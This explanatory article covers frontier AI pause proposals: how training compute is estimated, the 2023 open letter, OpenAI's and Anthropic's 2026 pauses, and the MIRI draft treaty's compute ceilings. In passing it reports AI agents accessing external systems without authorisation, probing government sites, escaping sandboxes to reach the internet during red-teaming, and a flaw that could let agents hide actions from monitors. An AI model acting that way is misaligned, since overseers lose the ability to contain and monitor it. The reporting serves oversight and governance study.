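# What a Frontier AI Pause Would Cover: Compute Limits, Capability Thresholds and Research Restrictions

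## What a pause would act on

A frontier AI pause halts a defined set of activities that companies use to develop the most capable AI models, for a fixed or open-ended period. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in late 2026. The idea of a pause became widely known in March 2023 through an open letter that called for a six-month halt. It resurfaced in 2026, when the leading companies had begun to delegate parts of AI research to their own models.

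An AI pause might stop large training runs, all models above some level of ability, research into better training methods, the manufacture of chips, or only the release of finished products. In 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing among people who all thought AI dangerous. They could not agree on what they meant by "pause", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*.

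### Pause, pacing and ban

Since the summer of 2026, much of the debate has used another term, "pacing". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when AI above a specified capability level appears in a given jurisdiction. By that definition, a pause is the bluntest form of pacing. Gentler forms let training continue with less computing power, or with older models doing the research. AI Futures Project treats a temporary pause as a stopgap until there are rules that allow training to resume.

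The word "pacing" spread through a statement that 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026. They asked the US government to support work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask for any change of speed now. The commentator Zvi writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that using "pacing" instead of "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown" was one of the choices that let so many people sign. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he quotes the AI safety writer Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to declining to bolt a rocket engine onto the car. Some people support one and reject the other. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues for pacing and calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

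Pacing can also be conditional. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, would set thresholds for automated AI research and act only once a company crosses one, by steering that company's resources towards safety work or wider use of existing AI. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that delaying a finished model's public release does not count as pacing, because capabilities inside the company keep growing at the same rate.

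A ban has no planned end. Most proposed limits on frontier AI are meant to end eventually, because a broad restriction also gives up the technology's benefits, as Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. The difference between a pause and a ban is less clear when the pause is long. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed halting the training of new frontier models for perhaps ten years. An open-ended pause with no stated conditions for lifting it would be hard to tell from a ban while it lasted.

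### One model, from first experiment to release

Suppose a company plans to build a model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Months before the main run, its researchers train many small models to compare designs, data mixtures and training methods. A limit on the size of any single run would not cover these experiments, because each is tiny. To stop them, a rule would have to restrict the research itself or the total computing power used for it. *The Closing Window* (2026) pairs a limit on large runs with restrictions on research that raises general-purpose capabilities, since better methods would let developers get more from runs below the limit.

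Pretraining follows, and usually takes the most computing power. The model learns to predict a very large body of data, mostly text, on thousands of chips that work together for weeks. This is the easiest stage to restrict in advance, because the company must plan the scale of the run before it starts. But nobody can test the model at that point, because it does not yet exist.

The pretrained model then goes through post-training. Engineers fine-tune it on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a scoring process grades them, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A rule could cap the computing power used for post-training, or forbid post-training on certain models. A pause that covers only "new" models would let a company keep improving old ones indefinitely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature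 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, closes that gap with a separate limit on the post-training of models that predate the agreement.

Evaluation comes next, though in practice testers also work on partly trained versions. At this stage, a rule can base a pause on what the model can do. Under the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a developer whose model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities stops certain research and development, and other developers stop related work once notified. The drawback is that the model already exists by then, and Rodriguez (2026) notes on the 80,000 Hours podcast that hackers could steal it.

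A company's staff use a new model to write code and run experiments before any customer sees it. Rules on release do not cover this internal deployment, yet it may matter most for the speed of progress. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that every new frontier model speeds up work on its successor even if it never leaves the company. A rule could impose a waiting period before staff may use a new model for research, or ban that use entirely.

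When a company sells access to a model, the model stays on servers that the company controls or rents, so a regulator can delay sales, attach conditions to them or order them to end. If the company publishes the model's weights (its trained parameters), anyone can download, run and modify the model. No later order can recall those copies, so a rule can restrict the model only if it applies before publication.

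### How large is a training run?

The usual yardstick for a run's size is FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. FLOP/s, by contrast, is a speed, the number of operations a chip or cluster performs each second. For the transformer models that dominate the field, engineers estimate the total with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a unit of data, often a word or part of one. *Do VSR Models Generalize Beyond LRS3?* (2023) explains where the 6 comes from. Passing one token forward through the model takes about 2 operations per parameter. Passing the error signal backward, to work out how each parameter should change, takes about 4 more. Training a model with 10^11 parameters on 10^13 tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

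The formula is rough. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) reports that empirical studies put the factor between 5 and 8, which would place the example between 5 and 8 × 10^24 FLOP. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open model with 70 billion parameters, instead counts the operations in each part of the network and arrives at 6.74 × 10^24, close to the example. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters on each token, the convention is to count only the active parameters, as *ÜberWeb* (2026) does. The same paper shows why parameter counts alone mislead. Qwen3-8B has less than a tenth of the parameters in the example above, but it trained on 36 trillion tokens and so used 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than a quarter of the example's total.

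Reinforcement learning complicates the count because the model must generate the outputs it learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts roughly 10 operations per parameter per token: 2 for the forward pass that generates the outputs, 2 for a forward pass through a reference copy of the model, and 6 for the update. If a rule's definition of training covered only the update, a run of 10^24 FLOP would be counted as 6 × 10^23.

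A second way to estimate compute starts from the hardware. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues multiply training time by the number of chips, their peak speed and the utilisation rate, which is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30–50%. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so at 40% utilisation it sustains about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At that rate, the example needs about 174,000 chip-days, or 2,000 H100s for 87 days. The same cluster would need 116 days at 30% utilisation and 69 days at 50%.

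Published conversions use different assumptions. The commentary to the 2025 draft treaty gives about one week for 10^22 FLOP on 16 H100s, which implies that every chip sustains 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40% of that rate, the run takes 18 days. The European Commission (2025) lists both a hardware-based and an architecture-based method in its guidelines on general-purpose models. The two can agree well where good records exist. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) puts the training of a small protein model at about 9 × 10^20 FLOP by the formula and 10^21 from published training data. Errors of this size hardly matter when a run is ten times above or below a threshold, but they matter a good deal to a company that plans to stop just short of it.

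### Four choices

Every pause has to settle whom it binds, what activity or quantity it limits, where the line lies, and what it exempts.

A pause could bind everyone, but Villasenor (2023), in *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, doubted that a government could easily list the companies and universities that would have to certify compliance. Anthropic's legislative framework combines a minimum amount of training compute with a test of company size, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. David Bellamy, whose institute in the United Arab Emirates is by his own estimate about six months behind the leaders, told WKAR in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) that under an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model today would dominate the market. He has an obvious interest in saying so,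 and he is probably right. But if a pause bound only the leaders, firms like his would catch up and later build the models it was meant to prevent.

A pause could limit compute per training run, measured capability, the use of AI in research, chips or release. A limit on chips would apply much earlier in the process of building a model. The ten-year proposal, which two of its authors explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, would end production of chips that can train frontier models and replace them with chips suited only to inference, the running of finished models. Where to set the limit depends partly on how close to dangerous one believes current models are, and proposals differ by several powers of ten.

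*What's in a Pause?* finds wide agreement that a pause would leave current systems in service and let academics keep studying them. *The Closing Window* would also permit inference on existing models, because it considers them not catastrophically dangerous. If a catastrophically dangerous model appeared, the paper would favour monitoring even small clusters able to run it. The exemption therefore depends on a factual judgement about today's models and would lapse if that judgement changed.

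### What makes a line good

A line is over-inclusive when it catches harmless activity and under-inclusive when it misses activity it is meant to stop. Almost any workable line does some of both, because it uses something measurable in place of the danger itself. An article listed by the Institute for Law & AI calls this mismatch "governance misspecification" and examines compute thresholds as an example. Advocates of such thresholds acknowledge the problem. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) calls compute a pragmatic but indirect proxy for risk, and according to the commentary to the draft treaty, the treaty's drafters would rather limit training by what the finished system can do.

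Lowering a compute threshold catches more of the dangerous training runs, but also more of the harmless ones. Adding a second condition can work better than lowering the threshold. The European Commission, for instance, treats a model as general-purpose only if it passes a compute threshold and can also generate language or certain kinds of media. How many harmless runs to cover depends on which harms one fears. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, and want interventions to target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.

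Even a limit that precisely targets the danger is of little use if nobody can check compliance. Villasenor expected a US moratorium to depend on self-reporting, with violations nearly impossible to detect unless a whistleblower came forward. That seems too pessimistic for the largest training runs, which need sites, electricity and chip deliveries that outsiders can trace, though outsiders can't tell what the chips are computing just from their presence. His assessment fits decisions inside a company much better. When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had delayed a pretraining run, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that no outsider had seen the original start date or would see the new one.

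A compute limit must also remain useful as AI development advances. Training compute for AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, the largest training runs would reach a limit set at ten times the current maximum in about 19 months. Better algorithms also weaken the limit, since developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the limit regularly, using broad capability tests to decide by how much. This would keep the limit current but give companies less certainty when planning.

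### Seven test activities

Applying the rules to the same cases shows most clearly how they differ. The seven cases below range from the most obvious target of a pause to ordinary commerce. The chip figures assume 40% utilisation, as above.

| No. | Activity | Training compute | H100 chips and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pretraining a new general-purpose model | 10^27 FLOP | About 320,000 for 90 days |
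| 2 | Reinforcement learning on a model that predates the pause | 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 for 29 days |
| 3 | Fine-tuning a downloaded open-weight model | 10^21 FLOP | 8 for about 4 days |
| 4 | Training a protein-structure model | 10^23 FLOP | 100 for 29 days |
| 5 | An interpretability experiment on an existing frontier model | Little or none | Varies |
| 6 | Serving an existing model to customers | None | Varies with demand |
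| 7 | Using an existing model to design and run experiments for its successor | That of the experiments | Varies |

The 90 days for the pretraining run come from an Epoch AI researcher's comment, under *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, that large runs often reach that length. Nearly any pause on development would stop this run. The reinforcement learning run is a thousand times smaller and doesn't create a new model in the ordinary sense, but it could make an existing one considerably more capable. Fine-tuning an open-weight model takes so little hardware that a university group or a small firm could do it unnoticed.

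The protein-structure model predicts the shapes of molecules and cannot write text, yet it uses a hundred times the compute of the fine-tuning run. A rule that counts only operations therefore ranks the two in the wrong order for most purposes. Safety researchers need frontier models for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an output, but their findings may also help build a stronger model.

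The last two activities can look identical from outside, since in both an existing model runs on existing chips and produces text and code. A customer may use that output to draft a contract, while the company's researchers may use it to choose the training method for the model's successor.

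## What the 2023 letter and the companies' own pauses covered

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) used an existing product as its limit. It asked every AI lab to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for six months or longer. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, lists 31,810 signatures.

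The labs did not pause after the 2023 letter. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted parts of their own work for days or weeks at a time, but this was mostly work that the letter's proposed pause would not have covered.

### Six months, and nothing above GPT-4

The letter addressed every AI lab and limited only training. Companies could go on selling GPT-4, publishing research and buying chips, and the signatories wrote that they did not want a pause on AI development in general. They wanted the labs to spend the six months agreeing on safety protocols that outside experts would audit. If the labs did not act quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

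But nobody had an agreed way to tell whether one model was more powerful than another. Training compute was the obvious candidate. The Future of Life Institute letter quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit the growth of compute used for new models. The signatories responded, "We agree. That point is now," but included neither idea in their request. A compute limit at GPT-4's level would also have required knowing how much compute was used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI had not published.

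Defining the pause by test scores would have required choosing the tests and deciding how to treat a model that beat GPT-4 at mathematics but lost to it at translation. Scores also come only after training, so a lab might not have learned that it had broken the pause until the run was over.

It was also unclear whether the letter's proposed pause covered further work on GPT-4 itself, because more reinforcement learning could make it better than the version on sale. Under a literal reading, the pause covered that training, but most people probably took the letter as a call to stop building ever-larger models, which would have allowed OpenAI to continue.

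This vagueness did little harm in a petition, because in March 2023 only a handful of companies could train such a system, and they knew the letter applied to them. A regulator could not have used the same wording to decide whether a particular training run was legal. The signatories also wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" but did not explain how anyone would verify it.

### What OpenAI stopped in the summer

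Most of the 2026 pauses followed cases in which AI agents accessed external computer systems without authorisation during tests or training. OpenAI's first reported pause had a different cause and covered one model inside the company. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused access to a model built for long-running tasks because limited internal use had exposed new kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed.

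On the same day, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Containers are sealed-off spaces in which software runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company also paused inference by frontier models on its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. That also stops much reinforcement learning, because it depends on inference, and a model learning to write software needs to run its code.

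The statement, dated 18 August, also disclosed a two-week pause, by then over, in reinforcement learning on OpenAI's "latest models intended for deployment". That wording does not cover pretraining or reinforcement learning on models that OpenAI did not mean to release. OpenAI has written that the pause "did not halt all research". Some work resumed fairly soon through a more restricted path for running code, and the company then reviewed the rest one workload at a time. It gave safety and alignment work priority in its better-isolated environments. In mid-August, a significant number of workloads involving Astra, its unreleased next flagship, had still not resumed.

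OpenAI had a second reason for caution. On 7 August it had concluded that Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks largely on its own, a capability its internal safety rules class as "critical". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that members of OpenAI's technical staff had told a security conference that week that the company was slowing testing. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

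OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run therefore stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. The company used them to study how its models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. On 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

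Whether a run could proceed seems to have depended on whether its environment met the new requirements, which included stronger isolation for model-written code and tighter network controls. Size was probably not the deciding factor, since small runs went ahead in mid-August while the large one waited, and two weeks later the large one was running while some small ones waited. OpenAI also began to require automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that the monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Neither of OpenAI's statements gives a passing threshold for alignment, so a reader can't tell how close the large run came to staying on hold.

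### The September pause

OpenAI's next pause was much broader. After an incident on 20 September, it ended the affected training run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. It set two conditions for restarting: confirming that it had closed the gap in its network controls, and doing more red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The model involved in the incident would not resume training, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*.

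As written, this pause would stop even the use of an existing model to run experiments for its successor, because that work needs a model that can execute code. The 2023 letter would have allowed that use.

The scope of OpenAI's pause is less clear. "All other training" ought to include pretraining, but OpenAI's statement announcing the restart, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, mentioned only reinforcement learning and "internal inference". The word "internal" also suggests that customers kept their access, although the September wording, read literally, would have cut off anyone using the most capable models with tools. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) supports the narrower reading, since it places the changes in research environments separate from those that serve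 customers.

Before work resumed on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and gave them code and hints. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restricted its networks further. It then reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, a carefully limited claim. OpenAI said it had met both of its conditions, but Exame points out that OpenAI alone judged the safeguards good enough.

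OpenAI puts the length of the pause at 11 days, counting from the incident on 20 September. But the wider stop came after the company had ended the first run, and Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates that decision to Friday 25 September. If he is right, most of the work covered by the pause stopped for about six days. OpenAI told him that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

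### Anthropic's summer pause and winter delay

In mid-August, Anthropic was still arguing that it did not need a pause on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios. About two weeks later, it disclosed that after two incidents reported in late July, it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

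Anthropic's post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, reports that the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. An environment is the task and simulated surroundings in which a model practises, such as a network of computers that it has to defend. Pausing only the higher-risk environments limits what a model practises while letting the company keep training it on other tasks. A company that halts evaluations learns less about what its models can do, and any pause triggered by test results depends on that knowledge.

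The pause had probably begun by the mid-August statement. The statement is compatible with the pause, because stopping some training environments is a much narrower step than pausing a company's most capable models. But outsiders could not compare the two at the time.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would not begin pretraining its next model in November as planned. It would wait at least six weeks, until January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no particular incident prompted the delay; he wanted more time for security and alignment. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

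Of the 2026 measures, this one comes closest to the letter's original target, a new and more powerful model, though it applies to only one company. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledges in his notes that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some, but not all, of the lost time. Dozens of capabilities engineers have moved to safety, monitoring and safeguards teams, and more than 100 other employees are following. If it lasts, that transfer may slow capabilities research more than the postponed start date does. Anthropic now also waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

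Product launches were a separate matter. Anthropic is holding back some newer models from general release until its misuse classifiers improve, but Tech Trenches points out that Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Earlier in the year, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

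Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is a little under a quarter of the pause that the signatories of the 2023 letter asked for.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Models covered | Length and condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning, summer 2026 | Unauthorised agent activity in July | Reinforcement learning | Some other research, under tighter controls | Latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks; hardened environments and wider monitoring |
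| OpenAI, largest planned run | The same, plus Astra's possible "critical" cyber capability | One large reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Future versions of Astra | Until 28 August; new safety and security requirements in place |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An agent got past network restrictions | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference | Customer services, apparently | Most capable models | 11 days by OpenAI's count; gap closed and more red-teaming done |
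| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Unauthorised agent activity reported in July | External cyber evaluations; higher-risk training environments | Other training | Unreleased models, for the training pause | Several weeks; at Anthropic's own discretion |
| Anthropic, pretraining delay | No specific incident | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller-scale research; sale of existing models | One new base model | At least six weeks, to January 2027; Anthropic satisfied with security and alignment |

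### Could anyone outside check?

Tech Trenches makes the most detailed case that nobody could verify Anthropic's pause. Outsiders can't see the start dates, and Anthropic alone decides when the security and alignment work is finished. The announced dates are also imprecise, since a move "from November to January" could mean a delay of six weeks or thirteen.

The one piece of evidence with some legal weight is Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October ahead of its stock market listing. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, which seems right. But the filing cannot show how Anthropic used its chips during those weeks, or how much the continuing research offset the delay.

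The share price is weaker evidence. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is little indication of whether investors saw a real cost in the delay.

OpenAI's pauses have the same problem. Its two statements on the summer pause describe the scope differently, first as reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment and later as "certain frontier training". Neither gives the start or end date of the two-week pause. OpenAI disclosed the October restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so for three weeks outsiders had reason to think the pause was still on. None of this implies bad faith. Companies write these statements to explain themselves to the public, but an auditor would need start and end times, a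 list of runs and a record of what each cluster was doing.

A stop can also fail inside a company without anyone outside noticing. In August OpenAI told its staff to pause an activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was a false positive. Exame reports that in the September incident a person was reviewing the alert within minutes, but the expected automatic shutdown did not happen and the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but the public had no other way to find out.

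In June, before its own delay, Anthropic floated a coordinated global slowdown. It argued that the leading labs would all have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he did not think the proposal was "a genuine call to slow down". The later delay is some evidence against his view, since Anthropic acted without waiting for its rivals, but it does not meet the company's own standard for showing that a lab has slowed.

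The companies' main answer is to give outsiders access. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent specialists who are supposed to have the same access as employees. OpenAI has made a similar commitment. Evaluators with real access to a company's systems could settle the simplest disputes, such as whether a pretraining run had started. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has already reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic, which wants the industry to slow down, was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

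So far the access falls short of the promise. Zvi writes that the companies are not giving evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect their intellectual property. Access also does not guarantee that anyone verifies fixes. In October, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that neither organisation had verified the fixes.

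Amodei does not think voluntary steps are enough, and wants legislation that would bind every frontier developer. He also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Zvi objects that Amodei never explains how the company would find that out. An evaluator could confirm that Anthropic had stopped, but Amodei names no test result or event that would oblige it to stop.

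## A ceiling on the size of training runs

Under a legal ceiling on training compute, AI companies would no longer decide whether to stop. Any training run above the limit would be illegal, even if its developer believed it was safe.

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposed an early worldwide ceiling, which would ban developing AI systems above a level of computing power that governments would agree on. Later proposals set ceilings from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, so the loosest is a thousand times higher than the strictest.

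### The case for limiting compute

The strongest argument for a ceiling is that a dangerous model is easier to stop before it is trained than after. According to *The Closing Window*, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on only a few. To prevent a dangerous training run, governments need to watch a limited number of very large sites rather than every small cluster that could run the finished model.

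Deleting the model would not solve the problem. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and developers save many intermediate copies during normal training. A government could destroy every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival. The risk is greatest with a model that can do AI research, because simply running it could produce better algorithms for its successors.

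A ceiling is also predictable, because a developer and an inspector with the same plans for a run should calculate nearly the same compute total before it starts. Nobody can yet do that for a model's abilities. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous capabilities miss dangers nobody has thought of, whereas a compute limit doesn't require a list of dangers. A limit does require a link between compute and capability, which *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* finds partly in scaling laws, the regularities by which models improve as developers add data, parameters and compute. But scaling laws describe overall performance, not the scale at which a model will first be able to design a pathogen, so any particular ceiling is partly a guess.

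The third argument is that chips are scarce and countable, unlike code and most data, which anyone can copy. Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Governments could therefore track new chips from a handful of factories to the data centres that use them.

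All three arguments hold only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and models below the ceiling stay harmless. *The Closing Window* states both conditions. Better algorithms, and training spread over many small sites, could undermine both.

### The MIRI draft treaty

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published in November 2025. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, through restrictions that might last for decades. The agreement would limit compute and chips as follows:

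| What the limit applies to | Limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| A new training run | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training, including any training of a model that predates the treaty | 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training run | 10^22 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| A cluster of chips | 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

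An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100. A future chip that is four times as fast would count as four, so the limit would not loosen as hardware improves.

The draft defines "training run" broadly as any process that optimises an AI's parameters, including pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and self-play, in which a model trains against itself. It excludes prompting, which leaves the parameters unchanged. Scher and colleagues worry that the draft's definition of AI is so broad that it might cover spellcheckers. They kept it broad because a treaty limited to today's language models might encourage researchers to look for another route to superintelligence.

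The counting rule accounts for numerical precision, since chips can do more operations per second when each number uses fewer bits. Many developers now train partly in 8-bit arithmetic. Under the draft, a run's total is either the raw number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. A run of 10^24 8-bit operations therefore counts as 10^24, although a chip could do only half as many 16-bit operations in the same time. A developer using 32-bit arithmetic would have to count each operation twice.

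Article IV sets out the procedure for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Before the run starts, the developer's government reports it to a new technical body and provides the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the total compute. Two inspectors, one representing the United States and one China, must be at the facility and approve the run in writing. The code may use only methods on an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model's capabilities or behaviour look worrying. This capability check applies only to runs within the legal size limit.

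The requirement that both the United States and China approve medium-sized training runs is probably the hardest part to win support for. A drug company in France would need consent from both Washington and Beijing to train such a model, and either country's inspector could refuse. Scher and colleagues soften this by letting the technical body presume approval for activities it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The body may even let these activities exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. The United States and China could each veto these exemptions too.

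The technical body's director-general can change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, approves it.

Article IV's ceilings apply to each training run, but the definitions don't explain when several runs on the same model count as one. The two inspectors could refuse a series of medium-sized runs that looked like one large run, but no rule would support the refusal. Article IV also doesn't mention the compute used to generate training data, which can exceed the compute used for the training itself. Scher and colleagues leave many details to later annexes, which would need to cover both gaps.

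### Why those numbers

Scher and colleagues call their figures best guesses. Nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and they think a ceiling set too high could do far more harm than one set too low. They chose 10^24 FLOP because they did not expect models trained with that much compute and 2025 algorithms to be dangerous, and because they wanted a margin for improvements in algorithms.

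That puts the ceiling below the compute used to train models that were already in wide use. The draft lists DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. Arms control treaties have also set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and under the 1991 START treaty the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to phase out more than 4,000 warheads each.

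Millions of people have used models trained with more compute than this ceiling allows, without a catastrophe, which is an obvious objection to it. Scher and colleagues can fairly reply that a treaty would take time to negotiate and that the same compute yields more capability each year. They cite a threefold annual fall in the compute needed for a given capability. At that rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 with a run exactly at the ceiling a year after their paper's publication. Their argument from caution is less helpful for choosing a number, because it supports 10^23 over 10^24 just as well as it supports 10^24 over 10^25.

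The limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training is meant for models that were trained before the treaty. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had published the weights of many of them. Governments could not stop people from running those copies, but Scher and colleagues think they could stop large modifications. The treaty defines post-training as any training after a model's pretraining, so the limit would also apply to new models trained legally.

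The monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP is meant to spare hobbyists, who are unlikely to reach it by accident because doing so would take 16 H100s running for a week, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' peak speed. Models of this size had so far seemed harmless. By monitoring everything between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the technical body would also learn whether someone had found better methods despite the treaty's restrictions on research.

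The 16-chip limit restricts how quickly an unmonitored cluster can accumulate training compute. Under the same assumptions, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, or about five years with 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation. The chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any individual spends on computers. A lower limit would be harder to enforce because smaller clusters are harder to find, but Scher and colleagues concede that the limit might have to fall to eight chips.

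The chip limit does less to enforce the ceiling on post-training, because the same 16 chips would need only 73 days to reach 10^23 FLOP under the draft's assumptions. So the treaty would depend much more on inspections, informants and chip-sale tracking to stop large modifications of old models than to stop the training of new ones.

Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their host machines exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on the same task. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would therefore exceed the limit on chips per cluster if they were in one building. A cluster's total memory is separately limited to 1,280 gigabytes, because clusters with a lot of memory would make it easier to spread a large training run over several sites. The largest open models, at about one terabyte, would still just fit on an unmonitored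 cluster under this limit.

Much AI work would stay legal. Companies could keep serving their existing models, including those trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, and could keep owning their data centres as long as inspectors had access. Anyone could train models with less than 10^22 FLOP without approval. The draft encourages AI for specific purposes such as drug discovery and climate modelling, although larger training runs would still need approval.

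### Higher ceilings and limits on speed

Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in four proposals, including the MIRI draft. Two of the others set the prohibition at 10^27 FLOP: *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Miotti and colleagues, and a 2025 proposal by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

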